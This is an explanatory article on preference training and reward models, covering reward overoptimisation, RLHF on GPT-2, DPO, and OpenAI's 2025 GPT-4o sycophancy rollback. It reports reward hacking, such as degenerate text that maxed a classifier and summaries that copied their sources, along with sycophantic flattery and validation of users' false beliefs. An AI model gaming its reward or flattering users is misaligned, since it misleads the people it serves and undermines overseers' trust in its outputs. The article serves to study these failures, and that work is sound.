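In the first experiment, the reward was the length of the reply, so a judge's mistakes could not distort it. Choosing blocks with CD-Q from 6 continuations gave about the same length and divergence as best-of-50, and a better trade-off between the two than any of the trained models. Choosing blocks with the FUDGE-style scorer worked much worse, probably because its length predictions were noisier.

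Predicting what people prefer proved harder than predicting length. On helpfulness and harmlessness in conversations, reweighting single tokens improved little on the trained models. Choosing blocks improved on them substantially but fell short of best-of-n, and the same happened with summaries of Reddit posts. The prefix scorers may be limiting the results, since both agreed with people on only 63% of held-out human comparisons, while the full reward model agreed on 71%. Shorter blocks also generally did worse.

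The helpfulness scorer also made replies longer, although nobody had asked for longer replies. To undo this, Mudgal and colleagues subtracted a length reward when choosing among replies, which required no retraining. Replies returned to their usual length but lost some of the gain in helpfulness, so the scorer had partly been rewarding length.

### When the judge is wrong

A judge trained on a limited number of comparisons makes mistakes, and picking its favourite out of many replies tends to select ones it has overrated. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage by using a model in place of human judges. This "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. Gao and colleagues trained smaller judges, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised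 a GPT-3 model against each small judge and checked the results with the gold model.

The small judges' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n, its gain over a single reply followed a simple curve, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants fitted for each judge:

gain = d × (a − b × d)

The gain peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the divergence is four times as large. If a judge's peak came at 2 nats, or about 19 replies, the best of about 8,100 replies would be no better than a single draw. Gao and colleagues chose the curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results of an experiment with n up to 60,000.

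Larger judges and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size did little better than chance. Reinforcement learning against the same judges produced a similar rise and fall, but with far more divergence. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings, but it is evidence against relying on beta to make up for a bad judge.

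Random error alone would not produce the fall in quality. If a judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then picking higher-scoring replies still improves quality, by half as much as the score rises. Quality falls only if the judge's errors are worse among the replies it scores highest.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a bound. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall from a good comparison policy is at most

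C/n + e × √n

where e is the judge's typical error on the model's ordinary replies, and C is large when the model rarely writes the good ones. More draws shrink the first term, because a good reply is more likely to be among them. They enlarge the second, because rare replies that the judge badly overrates are more likely to be there too. If one reply in 10,000 gets an undeserved top score, best-of-4 will almost never meet one, but best-of-8,192 will meet at least one 56% of the time. The n that minimises the bound grows as the judge improves, with an eightfold cut in error allowing four times as many draws.

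In their experiments, Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, answered questions from three tests: GSM8K (school mathematics), parts of MMLU (mathematics and chemistry exams) and MATH (harder problems). Four judges each chose from 8,192 answers. The figures are the percentage lift in accuracy over a single answer:

| Judge | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B parameters) | −5.6 | −5.6 | 3.3 |
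| Gemma-RM (2B) | 4.1 | 7.6 | 15.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | 12.1 | 25.4 | 41.7 |
| Armo-RM (7B) | 13.1 | 16.2 | 21.7 |

The answering model and the number of answers are the same in every row, so the difference between a loss and a large gain comes entirely from the judge. The 3B judge beat the 7B judge on two of the three tests, so a larger judge isn't always better. The margins of error on MMLU are wide, at five or six points either way.

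Huang and colleagues propose an alternative that gives outlying scores less influence. It multiplies each reply's probability by (r − λ)/beta, or by zero if that is negative, with λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The multiplier grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. If the poem judge wrongly scored gushing replies 5 instead of 2, they would make up 91% of the tilted distribution at beta 1, but 52% of this one. With the weakest judge and a well-chosen beta, the method turned a 5.6% loss on GSM8K into a 0.9% gain. With the strongest judges, it made little difference on that test. Unlike best-of-n, it also has a performance guarantee that doesn't weaken as n grows.

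More recent work ties the limit to the data behind the judge. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* considers replies whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a judge has learned from M comparisons, a fraction p of all replies is relevant to any given prompt, and the chosen replies may lie at most K nats from the reference model, then the average true gain is at most about

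σ × √( 2 × min(K, log(pM)) )

When K is the smaller term, this gives the square-root relation between reward and divergence seen in early experiments. Tilting a normal distribution of rewards raises its mean by σ²/beta and produces a divergence of σ²/(2 × beta²) nats, so the gain is σ times the square root of twice the divergence. Once K exceeds log(pM), the comparisons hold no more information, and further optimisation can only fit the judge's errors.

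To test this, the researchers trained judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For each judge, they recorded the best true gain when choosing among n replies, for any n up to 8,192. With the smallest judge, the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99% of the variation in that peak, against 57% for M, although log M fitted almost as well. The pattern also held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. It held too when the researchers tilted the model's distribution instead of choosing the best reply, so over-optimisation is not specific to best-of-n. Even if every comparison were relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the theoretical ceiling by only 40%.

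### What it costs to leave the weights alone

Changing the weights takes a lot of computation once, but afterwards each request needs only one reply. Best-of-n needs n replies and n scores for every request, and the user sees nothing until the last reply is complete. Choosing block by block means the user waits only for the first block. Mudgal and colleagues combined the two approaches by applying their block method to a model already trained with DPO, and 8 continuations then did about as well as 32 had without the training.

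Selection is much easier to undo than fine-tuning. Setting n to 1 restores the original model, and an operator can reweight several judges for each request, whereas fine-tuning would need a new training run for each combination. A prefix scorer can also work with models other than the one it was made for. Mudgal and colleagues used theirs with two other PaLM 2 models without retraining it, and it performed about as well as best-of-n.

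However, anyone who obtains the frozen model without the judge gets its original behaviour, including whatever the judge was meant to screen out.

Changing the weights can also move a model further from the original than selection can. Best-of-n always draws from the original model, so its divergence from that model grows only with the logarithm of n, and reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 replies. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the model that the previous one produced. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A reply that was once too rare to draw can become common if the steps toward it also earn reward. Developers sometimes use selection to make training data. Meta, for example, fine-tuned Llama 2 on best-of-n replies, so that users got some of the benefit of the judge's choices from a single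 draw.

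## Training GPT-2 to write in a chosen style

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI developed what became the standard way to train a judge's preferences into a language model's weights. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, with 774 million parameters, to continue stories in a style that human labellers preferred. Most earlier work on learning a reward from human judgments had used simulated settings such as Atari games and robotics.

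### Five thousand comparisons

In each task, the model read an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from BookCorpus, a collection of novels, and wrote the next 24 tokens. The goal was a happy continuation in one task and a vivid description in the other. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-2 on BookCorpus and lowered its temperature to 0.7, so the reference model already wrote passable fiction.

Labellers hired through Scale AI saw an excerpt with four continuations and picked the best. For the first task, they were instructed to choose the "most positive and happy continuation" and to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, however cheerful it was. For the second task, they were to judge the continuations only on physical details.

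The reward model was a copy of the language model with a new final layer. It was trained with the Bradley-Terry formula, extended from two options to four, so the probability of picking continuation i is exp(r(i)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all four. The labels were noisy. On the happiness task, two labellers chose the same continuation 38% of the time, while two of the researchers did so 62% of the time. Random picks would match 25% of the time.

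### The training loop

For each continuation y, the training software computed a modified reward:

R(y) = r(y) − beta × log( q(y) / p(y) )

Here q is the model in training and p is the reference model. The tilted distribution is the choice of q that maximises the average of R over continuations drawn from q.

In each round, the model wrote 1,024 continuations and the reward model scored them. The software subtracted the penalty from each score, and PPO adjusted the model's parameters to make continuations with a high R more probable. A run covered 2 million continuations, or about 2,000 rounds. A continuation without a full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens got a fixed reward of −1.

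Runs with the same beta sometimes ended at very different distances from the reference model. To make them comparable, Ziegler and colleagues chose a target distance and let the software adjust beta:

error = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new beta = beta × (1 + 0.1 × error)

The target was 10 nats for happiness and 6 for description. If the model is 10% beyond the target, beta rises by 1%. No adjustment exceeds 2%, so doubling beta takes at least 35 adjustments.

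A KL divergence of 10 nats from the reference model allows a large change in what a model writes. A model that writes only one kind of text has a divergence of at least −log P nats, where P is how often the reference model writes that kind of text. At 10 nats, a model could therefore always write a kind of text that the reference model produces about once in 22,000 tries.

The labellers judged style, and the researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. To see what happens without the penalty, they removed it and replaced the labellers with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. The model then responded to quite different excerpts with the same gibberish, built from words like "instantly" and "easily", and the classifier rated it 99.97% likely to be positive. Adding a bonus for varied output did not make the text coherent.

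Ziegler and colleagues used the same classifier to check how close training gets to the tilted distribution. They estimated this optimum by sampling many continuations from a smaller reference model and reweighting them by exp(reward / beta). After training on 2 million continuations, the models still earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same distance from the reference model, but longer training closed most of the gap.

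After the model was trained on 5,000 human comparisons, labellers preferred its continuations to the reference model's for 88% of excerpts in the happiness task and 86% in the description task. Training on 20,000 comparisons made no clear difference. Labellers also preferred the model trained on human choices to the one trained on the review classifier for 77% of excerpts. The same labelling workforce supplied both the training data and these judgements, so the results show that the model learned what those people chose, but give little evidence of whether the writing was good. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, published in ICLR Blogposts, reports reproducing the training with learning curves nearly identical to OpenAI's on the style tasks.

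The printed samples suggest how the model earned its reward. In one, three people walk up to a police counter, and the constable smiles. For the three excerpts in the paper's appendix, seven of the trained model's nine continuations contain a smile, and none of the reference model's nine do. Nobody asked for smiles, but they are an easy way to make 24 tokens of fiction look happy. Nine samples are too few to measure how often the trained model does this, but a reward for a broad quality seems to have favoured one easy sign of it.

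### A reversed sign

During the project, a change to the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. The researchers describe the error in the paper and in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019). They note that such a mistake would usually produce incoherent text, and the formula for R makes it clear why. Reversing all of R gives

−r(y) + beta × log( q(y) / p(y) )

which pays the model for leaving the reference. A model that always produced one string of random characters, with a reference probability of 10⁻³⁰, would collect a bonus of 69 times beta.

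In this case, the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the text stayed fluent. Neither the paper nor the post shows the faulty code, but a likely explanation is that the KL term changed sign twice, once by itself and once along with the rest of R. Two flips cancel, so the penalty works as usual while the reward points the wrong way. The optimum becomes

p(y) exp(−r(y) / beta) / Z

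For the poem model at beta 1, that gives 83% blunt replies, 15% balanced and 2% gushing. All are still sensible replies to a poem.

GPT-2 soon produced only sexually explicit text, even when given an innocent excerpt. The instructions had told labellers to rate explicit text very low, so the reward model gave it the lowest scores. The bug reversed the scores, so training rewarded explicit text the most. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop training, like the cord that any worker on Toyota's assembly lines can pull to stop production.

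This run is close to a controlled test of whether the reward's design decides what a model favours. If the KL term did change sign twice, the starting model and the penalty were the same as in a normal run, and only the reward was reversed. The result matched a single line in the labellers' instructions, which would be unlikely if it were a general side effect of training. But it was one accidental run, and OpenAI published no samples or measurements from it. The starting model also mattered, because training could only amplify explicit text that GPT-2 already wrote occasionally, though with a KL target of 10 nats it wouldn't have needed to write it often.

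### Summaries that copy

Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and posts from Reddit. They used 60,000 comparisons, collected during training so that labellers could judge the model's latest output. They told labellers to look for useful, accurate summaries and did not mention copying.

The trained model mostly copied. Whole sentences from the source made up 71% of its sentences on Reddit posts and 98% on news. When researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, the copied ones were also the most accurate:

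| | New sentences, news | New sentences, Reddit | Accurate summaries, news | Accurate summaries, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 91.7% | 96.3% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Reward training | 2.5% | 29.0% | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| SFT on human summaries | 83.6% | 96.9% | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| SFT, then reward training | 69.6% | 94.0% | 20 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

Copying is the easiest way to be accurate, so a reward for accuracy could have taught the model to copy even with careful labellers. That doesn't explain why labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They liked an even cruder method, copying the first three sentences, more than the model's summaries. The researchers thought the human summaries captured the message better. OpenAI concluded that labellers chose whichever summary copied because this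 let them work fast.

The model therefore learned to produce what earned a high reward, and the reward was based on how people rated summaries when working quickly. OpenAI put more effort into the labels in its next summarisation project. According to an account of *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI hired a few contractors at a flat rate, which removes one reason to rush.

As the last row of the table shows, training that began from a model already fine-tuned on human summaries produced far less copying, although labellers preferred the model that copied heavily for 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles. Starting from the fine-tuned model evidently prevented training from reaching the output that labellers would have rewarded most.

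### Removing the reward model

The 2019 system needed a reward model, a stream of fresh samples and a reinforcement learning algorithm, and a bug in any of them could spoil a run. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on the comparisons directly. The derivation starts from the tilted distribution:

t(y) = p(y) exp(r(y) / beta) / Z

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

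r(y) = beta × log( t(y) / p(y) ) + beta × log Z

So if we know the best model for some reward, we can recover the reward from it, apart from the term with Z. That term is the same for every reply to a given prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels and nobody has to compute Z:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−D))

D = beta × log( t(a) / p(a) ) − beta × log( t(b) / p(b) )

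This holds in the poem model. At beta 1, the optimum makes gushing replies 3.43 times as likely as before and balanced ones 1.26 times as likely. The logarithms of those ratios, 1.23 and 0.23, differ by 1, which equals the gap between the original rewards.

DPO replaces t with the model in training, q, and adjusts q to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a preferred reply w and a rejected reply l, the loss is

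L = −log( 1 / (1 + exp(−D)) ), where D = beta × log( q(w) / p(w) ) − beta × log( q(l) / p(l) )

The loss is small when training has raised the preferred reply's probability, relative to the reference model, by a larger factor than the rejected reply's. Beta times the log of this factor acts as a reply's reward, so the language model also serves as its own reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any reward up to a constant for each prompt.

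At the start, q equals p, so D is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Each training step pushes the probability of the preferred reply up and that of the rejected one down, with a weight of beta / (1 + exp(D)). At beta 1, a pair that the model already orders correctly by 2 points gets a weight of 0.12, while a pair it orders wrongly by 2 points gets 0.88. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong. The researchers found that a similar method without this weighting could make the model produce nonsense.

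Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on a task much like the one from 2019, training GPT-2-large to complete film reviews positively. Across 22 runs of several methods, DPO got the highest reward at every distance from the reference model. It beat PPO even when PPO had direct access to the classifier that defined the reward. In theory both methods have the same optimum, so the difference must come from how close each gets to it. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 chose DPO's output over human-written summaries about 61% of the time, and PPO's about 57% of the time.

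DPO still requires people to design the reward, but they do so by choosing the preference pairs, the reference model and beta. If labellers favoured copied text, the model would learn that bias directly, and there would be no separate reward model to inspect for it.

### When the preferred reply becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, and the gap can grow while both probabilities fall. Suppose labellers prefer the balanced reply to the gushing one, and training moves balanced from 0.30 to 0.10 and gushing from 0.10 to 0.01. At beta 1, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.26, even though the preferred reply is now a third as likely as before. The blunt reply, which was not in the pair, has risen from 0.60 to 0.89.

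Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They reproduced it in about the simplest setting possible, with a single prompt that asks whether the model agrees with a statement and a one-word answer. After a round of SFT on the preferred word, they ran DPO on one pair of words. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

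| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", but also "yes", "Yeah" |

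The first row is harmless, since the model still agrees. In the others, some of the probability went to words with the opposite meaning.

Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can also raise the score of "Yes" relative to both, because of how the model scores words. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers, holds another list for each word in its vocabulary, and scores a word by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Training on a pair of words shifts the text's list in the direction of the preferred word's list minus the rejected word's list. Suppose each word has two numbers, one for emphasis and one for agreement: "No" is (1, −2), "Never" is (2, −2) and "Yes" is (0, 2). "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 0), and a step in that direction changes the score of "No" by −1, of "Never" by −2 and of "Yes" by 0. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains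 on both. "No" and "Never" have the same number for agreement, so it cancels out of the difference and the update does nothing to preserve the disagreement.

Something similar happens with whole replies. Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The training had moved probability from the preferred refusals to replies that complied with the requests.

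Replies that no labeller preferred became more likely, which counts against the simplest version of the claim that a reward's design decides which outputs a model favours. The tilted distribution does not predict this either. If the data covered every pair of replies and training reached its optimum, the comparisons would determine all the ratios between the replies' probabilities. Real data cover only a few replies per prompt, and the model's internal representations determine how the probabilities of the others change.

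The choice of pairs still matters a lot. *DPO-Shift* (2025) links displacement to pairs whose preferred and rejected replies are similar, which are common in datasets where several models answer the same prompt and GPT-4 picks the best answer. It also finds displacement on prompts outside the training data. Razin and colleagues measured the similarity between the model's internal representations of the two replies in each pair, and removed the most similar pairs. This preserved refusals better than adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards the model for giving the preferred reply a higher probability.

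## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

Ziegler and colleagues trained each of their GPT-2 models with one learned reward. Developers of commercial chat products combine several, so they have to decide how much weight to give each. In April 2025, OpenAI added a new reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The updated model praised and agreed with users so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

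### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff watched the early feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had by then called the model "too sycophantic and annoying", as Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*.

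In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback and said that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Its second post, on 2 May, describes the training in more detail.

### Adding rewards together

OpenAI trains each version of GPT-4o with SFT and then with reinforcement learning, in which it rates replies on several signals. These cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. OpenAI writes that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape how the model ends up behaving. It has not published the formula, but the simplest way to combine signals is a weighted sum:

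r(y) = w₁ × r₁(y) + w₂ × r₂(y) + …

In the tilted distribution, a sum of rewards becomes a product of multipliers:

t(y) = p(y) × exp(w₁ r₁(y) / beta) × exp(w₂ r₂(y) / beta) × … / Z

Halving a signal's weight therefore weakens that signal exactly as much as doubling beta would, without weakening the others.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

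The poem model can illustrate how this might happen, using invented rewards rather than OpenAI's. Suppose a primary reward gives blunt, balanced and gushing replies scores of 1, 2 and 0, while a user-approval reward gives them 0, 1 and 3. The reference probabilities are still 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and beta is 1.

| | Blunt | Balanced | Gushing | Average primary reward | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
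| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Primary alone | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 1.54 | 0.64 |
| Primary alone, half weight | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 1.38 | 0.59 |
| Primary plus approval | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| Primary at half weight, plus approval | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 1.04 | 1.58 |

With both signals at full weight, the primary reward scores balanced replies two points higher than gushing ones, and approval does the reverse. The two cancel, so gushing replies are a third as common as balanced ones, as in the reference model. Halving the primary weight gives gushing replies a one-point advantage in total reward, which makes them almost as common as balanced ones.

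The two changes together also add more gushing than the sum of their separate effects. Halving the primary weight adds about 3 percentage points of gushing, and adding approval adds 18, but making both changes adds 36. OpenAI tests many adjustments independently before combining them, and it reports that each of the April changes had looked beneficial by itself.

If the weights must sum to one, adding a new signal lowers the primary signal's weight, even if nobody intends it. In the poem example, giving each signal a weight of one half raises gushing from 0.03 to 0.16.

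### Why the tests looked good

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat. It also runs safety tests, asks experienced staff to try the model, and gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of people using the current version. The offline results for the April update generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model tracked sycophancy.

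The A/B test measured usage, side-by-side preferences and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Thumbs ratings were also part of the new reward, so the test was unlikely to reveal that the reward was misleading. In the poem example, a test of user approval would rank the last row of the table first, with an average of 1.58, compared with 0.64 for training on the primary reward alone. But that row has the lowest primary reward in the table, lower than the untrained model's.

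Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because users who tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI also wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. A New York Times investigation, summarized by The Decoder in *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, gives a different account. According to the investigation, a version labelled "HH" did best in A/B tests because people came back to it more often, but the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it.

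### Whether people reward agreement

Training on approval increases sycophancy only if people tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI has not published its thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, but researchers have studied similar judgements.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted a statistical model to predict from these features which reply the labeller had preferred, and it was right for 71.3% of pairs it had not seen. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors that a reply would be preferred, and truthfulness also made this more likely.

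A reply that wins 56% of comparisons has only a six-point advantage, but training with a beta of 0.1 would multiply its odds by 11.

Agreement is often the right response, however. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used a language model to score how agreeable each reply was and to judge whether the user was right. In HH-RLHF, labellers preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points, with the rest tied. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies to their own prompts, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where agreement was appropriate.

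When the user made a false claim about morals or relationships, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly against it, by 2.3 points. The datasets differ in more than who rated the replies, but the pattern fits a conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) that training data will favour agreement most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because someone with a mistaken belief is likely to prefer a reply that shares it. Nobody has tested this directly. If it is right, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are an especially risky reward, since the person giving them normally wrote the prompt.

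### From a slight preference to a changed model

Shapira and colleagues also work out when reward training makes a model more sycophantic. Let a be the share of the reference model's replies that agree with a user's false claim. Let m₁ be the average of exp(reward / beta) over those replies, and m₀ the average over all the others. The tilted distribution changes the share by

a × (1 − a) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

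The formula applies to any habit. For gushing in the last row of the poem table, a is 0.10, m₁ is 20.09, m₀ is 3.56 and Z is 5.21, which gives a rise of 0.29, from 0.10 to 0.39.

Sycophancy grows when m₁ exceeds m₀. The change is usually small if the model almost never agrees with false claims to begin with. Because the reward is in an exponent, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can outweigh many with low scores, so sycophancy can rise even when agreeing replies receive a lower average reward.

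Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. When they applied best-of-n to an SFT model, drawing more replies increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

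A single reward model can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the prompts. That may help explain the mixed results that Sharma and colleagues got with the preference model for Claude 2. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier Claude model, the chosen replies were less likely to repeat a user's mistake without correcting it. But the same fault became more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. Both tests used the same reward model, but the starting model, prompts and method differed.

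To isolate the effect of the reward, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with an automated judge and varied only the judge's instructions. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores a group of replies to the same prompt and favours those above the group's average. They chose 20 appealing values, such as empathy and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write a scoring guide for each without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". A second guide for each value rewarded its opposite.

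After 1,000 training steps, models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposites and 37.9% for a neutral judge. For all 20 values, models trained to show the value agreed inappropriately more often than models trained on its opposite, and the average gap had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 6.0 points.

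The model, prompts and algorithm were the same in each pair of runs, so the scoring guides must account for the consistent difference. But the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions. A two-point rise over the neutral judge is also small, and users might not notice it.

### Sycophancy from earlier training

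A model can be sycophantic before anyone rewards it for pleasing people. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open models, SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. Their three tests covered giving up correct answers under pressure, agreeing with users' opinions, and protecting users' feelings when giving advice. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), every model's score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training.

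The largest later increase came during a different stage, RLVR, when Olmo 3's rate of agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points. It had risen by 2.2 points during the preference training that came before. It isn't obvious why a reward for correct answers would increase agreement with opinions, so this result fits poorly with the claim that a reward's design decides which outputs become more likely.

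"Sycophancy" may also cover habits with different origins. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models. Base models already shifted toward a wrong answer if someone in the prompt endorsed it, and a professor's endorsement moved them more than an unreliable stranger's. But they mostly kept a correct answer when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." After post-training, models gave in to that reply more often. In Tülu 3 the tendency was strongest after SFT, and DPO reduced it, while in Olmo 2 it grew at every stage.

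In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) find that sycophancy in Olmo 3 emerges during preference training, at the DPO stage, and that six similar training methods produce at least as much. Filtering out up to 60,000 training examples that seemed responsible did little to reduce it, although the same filtering worked for other behaviours. Looking for flattering replies in preference data may therefore miss part of the cause.

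These studies help explain why assistants are sycophantic in general. They are less helpful in explaining why one version of GPT-4o was so much more sycophantic than the version before it. Both versions presumably started from the same base model, so pre-training would have affected them equally. But SFT could have contributed, because each update to GPT-4o involves new post-training.

### What remains uncertain about the cause

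OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It did not publish the weight given to each reward signal or an ablation, an experiment that repeats the training with one change left out. Without either, outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

It is unclear how new OpenAI's use of the thumbs data was. In its first post, OpenAI described such feedback as part of how it normally shapes its models, but in the second it described an additional reward signal. Willison (2025), a software developer commenting on the second post, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the ratings this way before, despite collecting them for a couple of years.

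Memory is another possible cause. ChatGPT can draw on earlier conversations when it replies, which makes them part of the prompt. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested a similar effect on 14 models by placing a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before a question written for that user. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 7.0 points on average, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different user made little difference, so the effect depended on the profile matching the question. Real memories may be less complete than these profiles, and the test cannot show what happened in April 2025.

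The update also aimed to improve ChatGPT's default personality, and training a model to sound warm can itself make it more sycophantic.

### Correcting the reward

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch. Another option is to change the reward. Shapira and colleagues show that the smallest such change that stops training from increasing agreement with false claims is a penalty on every reply that agrees with one. The penalty is beta × log(m₁ / m₀) when that is positive. In the last row of the poem table it is 1.73 points, and subtracting it from the gushing reply's reward brings that reply's probability back to 0.10. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty.

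A developer could also penalise sycophancy directly in the reward. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) built a reward from weighted scores on a list of behaviours and fitted the weights to the preferences of Gemma, a Google model. Although Gemma had been following Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. When a negative weight replaced it, the trained model's ratings of a text depended less on whether the user had claimed to like it.

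Any such penalty needs a reliable way to tell flattery from justified agreement. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes an attempt to remove the bias toward agreement from inside reward models. The researchers could not reduce agreement with users' incorrect answers without also reducing agreement with their correct ones or making the reward model worse in some other way.

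## How a reward for playfulness filled ChatGPT with goblins

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins built up over several model versions, and OpenAI took months to explain it, whereas the flattery in GPT-4o was obvious within days. Users reported lines such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins", one of several examples in Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026). OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traces the habit to a reward used to train one of ChatGPT's optional personalities.

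### From two words to one personality

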